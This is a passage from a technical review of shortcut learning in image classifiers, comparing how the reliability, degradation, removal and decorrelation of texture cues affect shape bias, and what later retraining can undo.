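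This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a probe learns to ignore texture by seeing textures on digits they weren't assigned to. But it leaves open how well that learning generalizes. Park and colleagues could check this by withholding some combinations from training, such as a 3 with the texture assigned to 7, and testing the probes only on those.

### Textures laid over photographs

The fourth study used the photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Park and colleagues laid a texture over each photograph and varied how often it matched the object. They first fitted probes to seven fixed representations, with three random seeds each, and repeated the main conditions at four overlay strengths. The default strength was 0.35. Each cell gives the share of conflict images that the probes assigned to the class of the object, followed by the share assigned to the class of the texture:

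| Overlay strength | p = 0.10 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70.4% / 3.3% | 62.1% / 18.9% | 28.2% / 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% / 4.3% | 51.7% / 24.9% | 15.8% / 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 56.9% / 4.9% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 11.4% / 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.0% / 5.6% | 38.3% / 34.3% | 7.8% / 90.3% |

At every overlay strength, object answers fell and texture answers rose as reliability increased. The probes at p = 0.10 also appear to have ignored the texture almost completely. If a probe ignores texture and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it will name the texture's class by chance in one ninth of its errors. At the default strength that would be 43.1%/9, or 4.8%, and the measured rate was 4.9%. The expected and measured rates agree to within 0.3 percentage points at every strength. Stronger overlays lowered these probes' accuracy from 70.4% to 52.0%, probably by hiding more of the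 photograph.

The texture's availability mattered as well as its reliability. When the texture always matched, conflict accuracy was 40% of its level at p = 0.10 with a faint overlay and 15% with a strong one.

One would expect these results, including their ordering, from any classifier that fits its training data well, without giving early learning a special role. At the default strength, the object evidence gave the right answer about 57% of the time. A texture that is right 75% or 100% of the time is more reliable on average, so a classifier that follows it fits the training images better. At p = 0.75, object choices still outnumbered texture choices in the probes, which makes sense if the object was clear in many of the photographs.

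Park and colleagues considered another explanation, that probes trained with unreliable textures do better on conflict images merely because they fit their training data less closely. To test this, they looked for pairs of probes with similar matched accuracy. One pair used a vision transformer's outputs:

| | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture matches half the time | 89.4% | 72.5% | 8.9% |
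| Texture always matches, degraded images | 89.1% | 3.7% | 85.1% |

In a similar comparison with a ResNet-50's outputs, matched accuracies differed by at most 1.2 points and conflict accuracies by about 38 to 40.

The comparison answers the objection fairly well, since close fitting cannot explain a 69-point gap between two probes that fit equally well. However, the always-matching texture came with lower image quality, which could have made the objects harder to recognise. Poor recognition alone would have produced scattered errors, but 85.1% of the answers followed the texture. The researchers also picked the pairs after seeing the results, so they are better as counterexamples to the objection than as estimates of the size of the effect.

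Classifiers trained on highly reliable textures also tended to do badly on suppression images, so they relied on the texture as well as preferring it. Such a classifier would fail both on photographs with a misleading overlay and on photographs with no overlay.

### What one epoch of reliable texture did

Park and colleagues also trained networks end to end on CIFAR-10, so every weight could change. This experiment is their most informative test of timing because the texture's reliability changed partway through training.

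Conflict accuracy was 30.5% after an opening phase with low texture reliability, higher than after one with reliable textures. The networks then trained on images whose texture predicted the label. Conflict accuracy fell to 4.7% after one epoch and was zero by epoch 48. Matched accuracy ended near 100% regardless of texture reliability in the opening phase.

The advantage before the switch fits all three readings, since the networks had only been through the opening phase by then. That the advantage disappeared after the switch favours the end reading. Low early reliability also lowered the average over the run, so on either the early or the total reading these networks should have kept some advantage over networks that saw reliable textures throughout, but by the end they had none on this measure. Park and colleagues conclude that developers must keep the cue uninformative during later training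 too, and warn against treating an early phase of random textures as a "one-time inoculation".

But the test was harsh for two reasons. First, the texture was perfectly reliable in the second phase, which left no minority examples, so a network lost nothing by always following the texture. If the texture had been right 95% of the time, using the object would still have helped on the exceptions, and a small early advantage might have survived.

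The other reason is that the networks had not learned the objects well before the switch. Gradient starvation could hold back the shortcut only if the network already classified nearly every image confidently, and a network that recognises about 30% of objects does not. If its confidence roughly matches its accuracy, the gradient factor 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the correct label, starts at about 0.7, so most of the push towards the texture remains. In the study of shapes, conflict accuracy reached 81.2%, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.2, so early learning would have a better chance of protecting the intended feature.

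The small size of the networks may not limit the result further, because small networks appear to be more vulnerable to lasting effects of early data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained simple networks of different widths on three collections of small images. Some networks began with correct labels and others with random ones. All then trained mostly on correct labels until their accuracy levelled off. Narrow networks that began with random labels ended up much less accurate than those that began with correct ones, but in the widest networks the difference almost vanished.

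If early texture reliability worked the same way, its effect should have been easiest to find in small networks like those Park and colleagues used. This inference is uncertain because random labels teach a network to memorise, whereas a reliable texture teaches it a simple rule. Harwani and Zheng also found lasting effects in language models with up to a billion weights when the amount of training data grew with the model. A network's size relative to its task may therefore matter more than size alone.

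The artificial overlays are a more serious limitation. They let Park and colleagues set reliability exactly, which would be hard with natural texture. A cat's fur is part of the cat, varies from one cat to the next, and follows the shape of the body. An overlay has none of these properties, and learning to ignore it may be much easier than learning to rely less on fur. Park and colleagues restrict their conclusions to such controlled manipulations.

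### An experiment that would isolate timing

To test whether early reliability matters for its own sake, researchers would have to give every network the same images and change only their order. With CIFAR-10 and texture overlays, the experiment might go as follows:

1. Prepare two versions of every training photograph, one with the matching texture and one with a random texture.
2. Train one group of networks for 20 epochs on the matching version and then 20 on the random version. Train a second group in the opposite order, and a third on an even mixture for all 40 epochs. The texture's average reliability is 0.55 in every group.
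3. Train all three groups on the same closing block, at a reliability of 0.55.
4. Measure conflict accuracy after every epoch of the closing block, including on combinations of object and texture that never occurred in training.

The closing block is needed because the group that finished on random textures would otherwise have an advantage from having practised on them most recently. If the gap between the groups disappears during this block, it was a recency effect, but if it remains after accuracy has levelled off, the order of training had a lasting effect. The early cue reliability hypothesis predicts that the group that began with random textures will stay ahead.

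The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, needs to stay constant. Developers usually lower it during training, so later images change the network less than early ones. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes, and with a texture that matches the correct class 95% of the time in the reliable phase.

No study of image classifiers seems to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

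### The closest image studies

Some evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one set of images trains further on another. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) examined the shape-preferring ResNet-50 from the 2019 experiment. It had trained only on stylised photographs, whose textures are unrelated to their labels. After fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 79.7% of its shape-or-texture answers followed the texture, slightly more than for a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs. The early training had no visible benefit on this measure, just as in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, and here the textures were natural.

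*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases from pretraining tended to remain after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning images did not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that networks could inherit such biases, but that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning images could correct them. Neither study shows that biases persist because they were learned early, since pretraining and fine-tuning usually also differ in length, content and learning rate.

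Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on two successive tasks and put a shortcut in one of them. In one experiment, networks judged whether faces looked young, and the shortcut was the person's sex. When only the first task contained the shortcut, plain fine-tuning on the second removed its influence. When only the second task contained it, the networks also became biased on images from the first. Both results fit the view that reliance on a shortcut depends on the data seen late in training.

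In another of their experiments, networks classified small photographs of objects, and the shortcut was whether a photograph was in colour or greyscale. This time, a shortcut in the first task still affected answers on the second after plain fine-tuning. The two tasks had different classes, so the shortcut may have survived in features that both tasks used. Lee and colleagues suggest that networks forget some kinds of shortcut faster than others. They also found that methods designed to prevent forgetting made early shortcuts more persistent, since those methods preserve shortcuts along with everything else.

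Vision scientists have run stricter tests with equal exposure, because they want to know whether infants benefit from seeing poorly at first. In *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 50 epochs with blurred photographs and 50 with clear ones, in both orders. Networks that saw the blurred photographs first did best overall on clear and blurred test images, while the opposite order gave no such advantage. They found the same pattern with greyscale and colour. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) uses similar controls, reversing or shuffling the stages of colour and blur.

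Order affected the outcome in Vogelsang and colleagues' experiment, which is evidence against the view that only totals over training matter. But the two groups did not finish with the same block of training, so part of the difference may be due to what each group saw last. The experiment also removed colour or fine detail, whereas a test of Park and colleagues' hypothesis would leave it visible but make it uninformative. The results do confirm that experiments need to control the learning rate, since lowering it halfway through training improved networks' retention of what they had learned from the early images by up to six percentage points.

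Changing the emphasis over time may also be worse than keeping it constant. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) compared schedules for a method that balances the influence of majority and minority examples. Presenting easy or hard examples first worked less well than keeping the balance throughout. This result is consistent with Park and colleagues' advice, but it doesn't distinguish between the three readings.

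### Equal exposure in a simpler task

The study closest to the full design tested people and small networks. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs had three features with two possible values each, such as round or double wings, which gave eight different bugs. One feature predicted the answer for six of the eight, so it worked like a cue with 75% reliability, with the two exceptions as minority examples.

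Everyone completed 240 training trials, with the same number of trials for each bug, but in one of three orders. The researchers trained a small network on each person's exact sequence. They then estimated which rule each person and network was following in a final test:

| Reliability of the single feature during training | People who had learned the exceptions | Networks that had learned the exceptions |
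|---|---|---|
| Falls from 100% to 50% | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Stays at 75% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Rises from 50% to 100% | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Recency could explain this ordering, because those who did best had seen the most exceptions just before the test. Rubruck and colleagues therefore retrained the networks with the same closing block of 48 trials at 75% reliability. Networks that had started with a fully reliable feature still scored 4.0 points higher on the exceptions than those trained at a constant 75%, compared with 6.3 points higher without the closing block. Networks that had finished with a fully reliable feature no longer had a disadvantage. Before the closing block, the advantage of starting with a fully reliable feature appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that the researchers tried.

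Starting with a fully reliable cue thus made the networks better at handling the cue's failures, the opposite of the effect Park and colleagues propose. This effect outlasted that of recency, at least over 48 trials.

The task differs from shortcut learning in ways that could account for this. The single feature is part of the correct rule, so a network that learns it first has made progress, whereas an overlaid texture doesn't help a network recognise a truck. The test also used the same eight bugs as the training, so a network could succeed by memorising the two exceptions. A photograph classifier that memorised the minority examples would still use the shortcut on new images.

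A second experiment by the same researchers gave the original hypothesis some support. Networks first learned a different sorting task, in which the answer depended on either one feature or a combination of two. They then learned the task with exceptions at a constant 75% reliability. Near the end of training, networks that had begun with the one-feature task classified 70.8% of the exceptions correctly, compared with 73.8% for those that had begun with the two-feature task. Early experience with a single sufficient cue made the exceptions slightly harder to learn. Among the 1,027 people who did the same experiment, the type of first task had no significant overall effect on final test performance.

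## Degrading a cue and decorrelating it are different interventions

Blur hides fine patterns, but Park and colleagues argue that training a network on blurred photographs can fail to reduce its reliance on texture, because a texture may still identify the class in an image of poor quality. *Degradation* lowers image quality, for example by blurring, and may leave a cue as informative as before. *Removal* takes the cue out of the image. *Decorrelation* leaves the cue visible but makes it uninformative about the label.

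### Three treatments of a striped texture

Suppose there are ten classes of object, and every training photograph has stripes laid over it at an angle specific to its class. The stripes repeat every 16 pixels. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It reduces the contrast of the stripes to a fraction

e^(−2π²σ²/P²)

of its original value, where P is the spacing of the stripes and σ is the width of the blur, both in pixels. With σ = 4, the stripes keep 29% of their contrast. The photograph looks bad, but the angle is still readable and still gives away the class.

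A filter that deletes all patterns with a 16-pixel spacing would erase the stripes. A developer could also leave them at full contrast and choose the angle at random for each photograph:

| Treatment | Contrast of the stripes | Information about the label | A network that already follows the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (degradation) | 29% | 3.32 bits | continues to follow them |
| Filter (removal) | 0% | 0 bits | may follow them again when they return |
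| Random angle (decorrelation) | 100% | 0 bits | learns to ignore them |

Removal and decorrelation differ in the last column because training changes a weight only when a signal passes through it. If a filter erases the stripes, the weights that respond to stripes get no signal and stay much as they were. Random stripes still produce a signal, but relying on them causes errors, so the gradient weakens those weights. This is a simplification, since weights in a real network usually respond to several cues at once.

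The same blur can degrade one texture and remove another. If the stripes were 4 pixels apart, a blur of σ = 4 would leave less than a hundred-millionth of their contrast. Knowing that a network was trained on blurred images is therefore not enough to tell which intervention took place.

### Degraded images with a reliable texture

Park and colleagues' probe experiments included a condition in which the texture always matched the label but the images were degraded. The results for digits and for the CIFAR-10 photographs were:

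| | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, texture at chance | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| Digits, reliable texture, degraded | 87.3% | 3.8% | 79.6% |
| Digits, reliable texture, clear | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| Photographs, texture at chance | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| Photographs, reliable texture, degraded | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |
| Photographs, reliable texture, clear | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

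Degradation lowered the texture-choice rate somewhat, but most of the lost texture answers did not become object answers. On the photographs, the share of answers that matched neither cue rose from 3% to 17%, and conflict accuracy halved.

The suppression tests suggest why. Degrading the training images apparently obscured the objects but left the texture readable. When the researchers removed the texture from the test photographs, probes trained on degraded images scored 12.9%, barely above the chance level of 10%. Probes trained on clear images with a reliable texture scored 35.6%, and those trained with texture that predicted the class only at chance level scored 65.9%. The probes trained on degraded images chose the class that matched the texture 98.1% of the time on test images made almost entirely of texture.

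The two vision-transformer probes discussed earlier, which had nearly equal matched accuracy, fit this pattern. The probe trained on degraded images with a reliable texture scored 3.7% on conflict images, while the other scored 72.5%. Networks trained end to end on degraded photographs with a reliable texture got every conflict image wrong even before the later phase of training began.

The paper's main text does not specify the type or strength of the degradation. The results show that a degraded texture can remain a shortcut, but a different filter might have hidden the texture without obscuring the objects. The matched accuracy of 83.6% is oddly low for a texture that always indicated the correct class. The probes may have been trained on degraded images and tested on clear ones, in which case the change in quality caused some of their errors.

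The same paper contains some evidence that removing a cue helps. In the task with artificial shapes, several training schedules began with images that kept the shape's structure, such as silhouettes, masks and edge drawings. A small vision transformer scored 3.8% on conflict images after ordinary training and 64.3% when it began with a mixture of structural images. Training on degraded images whose texture still reliably predicted the class worked less well than making the texture less predictive at the start.

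### Training that begins with blur

Vision scientists have proposed that poor image quality early in life is useful. Newborns see only coarse detail, and their vision sharpens over the first months and years. Babies born with dense cataracts miss this stage because surgery and artificial lenses give them sharp vision from the start. They later have trouble judging how the features of a face are arranged. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, tested the idea by training a CNN to recognise faces from blurred images, sharp images, or one followed by the other. Starting with blurred faces produced filters that combined information over larger areas, and the network recognised faces better across a range of resolutions. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) disputed the advantage and pointed out that the comparison relied on test images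 with many levels of blur.

The benefit may be limited to faces. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, trained AlexNet either on the faces of 395 celebrities or on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They reduced the blur in the training images in five stages, from σ = 8 to none. By the end, the face networks could still recognise blurred faces, but the object networks could no longer recognise blurred objects, having shifted towards finer detail at each stage. Jang and Tong suggest that objects differ in so many small features that a network benefits greatly from switching to fine detail as soon as it is visible. Networks trained to classify only dogs, only birds, or things as animate or inanimate also lost their robustness to blur.

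A network that classifies blurred images well may still rely on texture when texture and shape conflict. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) therefore also tested their networks on the 2019 conflict images. They trained AlexNet on about 40,000 photographs in 16 classes. The photographs were all sharp, all blurred (σ = 4), half blurred in each batch, or blurred at first and progressively sharper, with only sharp images in the last 20 of 60 epochs. Compared with all-sharp training, shape bias rose most with all-blurred training, less with half-blurred batches, and least with training that went from blurred to sharp.

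Even after the largest rise in shape bias, the networks remained far less shape-biased than people. Their accuracy on stylised images also dropped a lot, so they may have learned shape less well than the rise suggests. In networks trained on 1,000 classes, blur had little effect on shape bias, but those networks seldom recognised either cue in the conflict images.

Beginning with blur had a surprisingly small effect, given how Yoshihara and colleagues set the learning rate. They divided it by ten every 20 epochs, so during the final sharp phase it was a hundredth of its starting value, which should have helped preserve what the network had learned from blurred images. Varying the learning rate and the length of training did not make the network clearly more robust to blur.

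*Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes a similar result from another group, where the benefits of starting with coarse images lasted only if blurred images stayed in the training set. The paper's own results showed more lasting benefits, so it is not settled for every task whether blurred images must stay in the set.

Strong blur throughout training has a larger effect. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight CNN architectures on photographs with five levels of blur, from none to σ = 8, in equal proportions. These networks had a much higher shape bias than standard ones, but still lower than people's. A milder mixture, in which most photographs were clear, raised shape bias only slightly.

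These results make sense if blur works mainly by removing fine texture. While the texture is missing, a network has to use other cues. Once every photograph is sharp again, texture predicts the label as well as before, and most of the object networks went back to relying on fine detail.

### The developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues obtained a much larger and more lasting effect with a fuller imitation of how human vision develops. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to design three filters that weaken during training. One blurs the image, another reduces colour, and the third imitates infants' poor sensitivity to contrast.

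The contrast filter splits each image into wave patterns and deletes the weak ones. A pattern survives only if its power exceeds

T = P_max β (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how severe the filter is at first and how fast it weakens. With β at 0.0001, a newborn network loses every pattern with less than about one ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest. The threshold reaches zero when C reaches 1.

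On a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the diet raised these to 70% and 65.0%. The most shape-oriented version reached a shape bias of 90%, and an intermediate one reached 83% at a cost of about four points of accuracy. Lu and colleagues tried the filters separately and together, training one network for each combination:

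| Filters that weakened during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Blur alone had little effect, as in the earlier studies of objects. The contrast filter had a far larger effect, and Lu and colleagues offer two reasons. First, strong coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, whereas weak ones carry texture with little recognisable shape, so the filter removes texture more selectively than blur does. Second, human contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than sharpness of vision, so the networks trained for longer without the weak patterns.

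Another of their experiments bears on the early cue reliability hypothesis. They kept the strengths and overall amount of filtering the same but presented the strengths in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the networks trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled ones, on average over three runs. The natural order ended with the clearest images, so a simple recency effect should have pushed those networks towards texture. This is fairly good evidence that training order can have a lasting effect on cue preference, although the experiment tested weakened texture rather than texture that was visible but unreliable.

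### Did the filters make texture less informative?

The results from the visual diet and from Park and colleagues' degraded images appear to conflict on whether poor images help. Both results could hold if the two treatments affected texture differently. Park and colleagues' textures were artificial overlays, one per class, and they remained easy to read after degradation. Fur and brickwork in ordinary photographs consist largely of fine or faint patterns, and the contrast filter deletes the faint ones. The diet may therefore have partly removed natural texture.

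Lu and colleagues did not measure how well texture predicted the label in their filtered photographs, so this explanation is untested. One could test it directly by filtering the photographs as for a given age, cutting them into small patches, shuffling the patches, and training a separate classifier to predict the label from them. If its accuracy fell sharply at young ages while a classifier trained on outlines stayed accurate, the filtering would have made texture less informative than shape.

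The check might instead show that the texture was still informative but harder to extract. Networks would then have learned shape because texture had become less available, even though its reliability had not changed. Under either explanation, poor images help only if they weaken the shortcut cue more than the intended feature. A developer cannot assume that a given filter does this, and in Park and colleagues' photographs the filter seems to have weakened the intended feature more.

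### Stylised images and other altered photographs

The stylised photographs in the 2019 study come closer to decorrelation. As Yoshihara and colleagues describe it, the method replaces each photograph's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting, so the new texture is unrelated to the label. It also removes the original texture, which degrades the cue. Both interventions may therefore have contributed to the 81% shape answers given by the ResNet-50 trained on these images.

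Li and colleagues list an accuracy of 60.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs for the network trained on stylised images, compared with 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50. Part of that loss must come from never having trained on ordinary photographs, and part may come from ignoring texture that helps to identify objects. Lu and colleagues found that, even after this training, the network's internal responses to scenes with hidden figures still grouped the images by scene rather than by figure.

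Developers routinely alter training photographs in milder ways, which is called augmentation. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) reports that augmentation affected texture preference much more than architecture did. Cropping photographs less tightly and adding colour distortion, noise and blur produced networks that chose shape in most cases where shape and texture conflicted. A tight crop often cuts off an object's outline and leaves its surface, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Colour distortion makes colour less informative about the label, so it is a form of decorrelation.

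Lu and colleagues also avoided very small crops, for much the same reason. Their standard network received ordinary augmentation too, including some blur and greyscale, but its shape bias was only 34%, so mild augmentation is evidently not always enough.

### Random cues in models that rate images

An experiment from October 2026 compared a correlated cue with a random one directly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied a vision-language model with seven billion weights that rates the quality of an image from 1 to 5. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded ratings close to the average human rating. The images stayed the same, but the researchers added one of four cues to the text of the prompt:

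- an arbitrary letter, A or B
- a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source
- an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50
- a neutral sentence that appeared eight times or once

In one group of models, the cue agreed with the quality of the image about 90% of the time. In the other group, the researchers shuffled the cues among the images. Afterwards they switched the cue on each test image and recorded how far the average rating moved:

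| Cue | Before training | After training with a correlated cue | After training with a random cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Source | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.01 |
| Length of text | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.01 |

The preliminary rating is the most interesting case because the model was already sensitive to it before training. Random assignment nearly eliminated this dependence, as the random stripes example suggests it would. The study had no group that trained without any cue, so it does not show whether removing the cue would have worked as well.

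The researchers also measured how closely the models' ranking of the images matched people's, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. Models trained with a correlated source statement or preliminary rating scored about zero when the cue was reversed. When it was absent, they scored 0.78 and 0.76 respectively, compared with 0.82 for models trained on random cues, so they had apparently learned somewhat less about the images themselves. Models trained with a correlated letter or text length showed no such loss when that cue was absent.

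These models rate images rather than classify them, and the cues were words in a prompt, which a developer can shuffle without changing the picture. Randomising an animal's fur does change the picture, and may damage the animal's outline or add artefacts that become cues themselves.

### The need to know the cue

A developer can decorrelate only a cue that someone has identified, and networks may turn to the cues that remain. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with their car photographs, where the background and a nearby object are both shortcut cues. One method they tested discards images until every combination of label and cue is equally common, which decorrelates the cue exactly. The table gives matched accuracy, followed by the number of percentage points lost when each cue misleads:

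| Training | Matched accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background balanced | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object balanced | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both balanced | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing the background eliminated the harm from misleading backgrounds but tripled the harm from misleading objects. Balancing made the nearby object no more reliable, but the background was no longer an equally reliable alternative. Balancing also left only about a tenth of the images, and small datasets favour simple cues. The loss of images cannot fully explain the increase, because a method that reweights images instead of discarding them also increased the harm from misleading objects, to 26.9 points.

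In Li and colleagues' experiments, treating one shortcut did not always make the network worse overall, although they compare the problem to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. When the background and the object were both misleading, accuracy was 28% after ordinary training, 57% after balancing the background, and only 31% after balancing the object.

Their evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Adding stylised images when training a ResNet-50's final layer reduced the model's dependence on texture, but increased the gain from a watermark on the carton class from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Across all classes, the watermark's harm hardly changed.

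When Li and colleagues treated both car cues at once, they avoided most of the trade-off. They swapped backgrounds and objects between classes in the photographs and trained a separate final layer for each kind of edit. Another layer estimated which kind of change a test image contained and weighted the other layers accordingly. Matched accuracy was 96.7%, and it fell by 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. The method needed no cue labels on individual images, but the developers still had to know which two cues to edit.

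Discarding images quickly becomes impractical as the number of known cues grows. If four cues like Alavi's, each right 95% of the time, are independent, all four are wrong in only one image in 160,000, so balancing every combination would reduce 1.6 million photographs to about 160. Editing the images avoids that loss where someone can separate the cue from the object, which is much easier for a pasted background than for fur.

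## What later training can and cannot undo

A developer who finds a shortcut in a trained network would usually rather repair the network than train a new one. Whether a repair can work depends on what has happened to the intended feature inside it. A layer *encodes* a feature if its outputs contain information about the feature in any form. The feature is *readable* if a probe can recover it from those outputs. The classifier *uses* the feature if changing it, with everything else held constant, changes its answers.

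A network can encode a feature that a probe cannot read. Suppose two units each output 0 or 1, and the feature is whether they differ. The two outputs determine the feature completely, but no linear probe gets all four combinations right. A network can also fail to use a readable feature, because the last layer may give it almost no weight. Each failure needs a different repair:

| State of the intended feature | Repair that could work |
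|---|---|
| Readable, but the classifier does not use it | Retrain the last layer on images in which the shortcut fails |
| Encoded, but not readable | Retrain some earlier layers, or change how the network combines their outputs |
| Not encoded | Train the whole network further on images that require the feature |

### Easy features that make harder ones less readable

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear probes to networks before and after training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Even in untrained networks, the probes could decode all three features better than chance. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to classify one feature kept that feature easy to decode or made it easier, and made the others harder to decode.

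Training could also suppress a feature that would have given the right answer. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be read almost perfectly from a trained AlexNet, but shape was harder to read in some layers than before training. The same happened to texture when it was paired with shape.

In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. One half of each list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature, which required XOR. A five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature predicted it 90% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

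A probe could still read individual bits with about 80% accuracy, even when they came from the half that did not help to predict the label. But if a probe recovers each of two bits with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets their XOR right only 68% of the time. A network can therefore keep some information about the bits that make up a feature without keeping enough to reconstruct the feature reliably.

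### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the intended feature often survives. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird at different rates, then tested them on ordinary backgrounds and on plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

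| Background matches the bird in training | Ordinary backgrounds | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognised the birds about equally well on grey backgrounds, whatever backgrounds were used in training. Those that did badly on ordinary backgrounds could evidently recognise the birds, but the background overrode the bird in determining their predictions.

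The repair trains a new last layer, with the rest of the network frozen, on a small set of images in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity photographs. Average accuracy on the training mix fell by about four points in both cases, as expected when a classifier gives up a predictive cue.

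These networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet includes many birds, so they may have had good bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, the intended feature, showed another digit, a garment or a vehicle.

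When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Probes fitted to balanced images could still identify the bottom digit or garment with high accuracy, but not the vehicle, which is consistent with the weak vehicle signal Yunis found in a similar task. When the top digit did not match the label in just 1% of training images, probes could identify all three kinds of bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

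Hermann and Lampinen's result could be more pessimistic because their task was different. Their hard feature was wrong 10% of the time, and the network had only 256 training examples. In the joined pictures, the intended feature was always right, so each exception to the shortcut pushed the network towards the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that easy features can suppress harder ones in constructed examples, but argue that networks learn the intended feature well in many practical cases.

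The results for texture are less encouraging. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on stylised photographs raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, so it still classified by texture more often than by shape when the two conflicted. Training the whole network on those photographs gave a shape bias of 81%.

A related network was trained on a mixture of stylised and ordinary photographs, then only on ordinary ones. Its final shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below that of a standard ResNet-50, yet it did better than the standard network on several test sets and adapted better to outlining objects. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had kept good shape features but that its last layer gave more weight to texture. If so, the later training had more effect on which features the network used than on which ones it encoded.

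### What the repair depends on

Researchers had found that retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the new images were as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. They first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's outputs for all training images of a class converge on a single point, but found no strong evidence of it within the usual length of training.

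They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training set and in the images used to retrain the last layer. Retraining gave a clear benefit only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original training set. The apparent exceptions had balanced the data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the original network classified badly. Last-layer retraining therefore applies balanced data with little computation, but it still requires a network that has learned the intended feature.

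A network can contain a feature that is hard for a new last layer to use. For a standard photograph, a ResNet-50's final convolutional layer produces outputs at 49 positions, and the network averages them before classifying. If a bird covers four positions, it contributes 8% of the average and the background 92%. A new last layer receives only the average, so it cannot give the bird's positions more weight. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes a method that replaces the averaging with a trainable weighting of positions. This method improved on last-layer retraining, but it should help less with a cue such as fur, which occupies the same positions as the animal.

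Training the original network with the spectral decoupling penalty improved the results of both methods, so the quality of the frozen features still mattered. According to *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), large frozen models such as CLIP encode correlations from their web data, and classifiers fitted to their outputs can inherit these correlations. Most methods for correcting the outputs require someone to identify the shortcut cue first.

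### Early blur and critical periods

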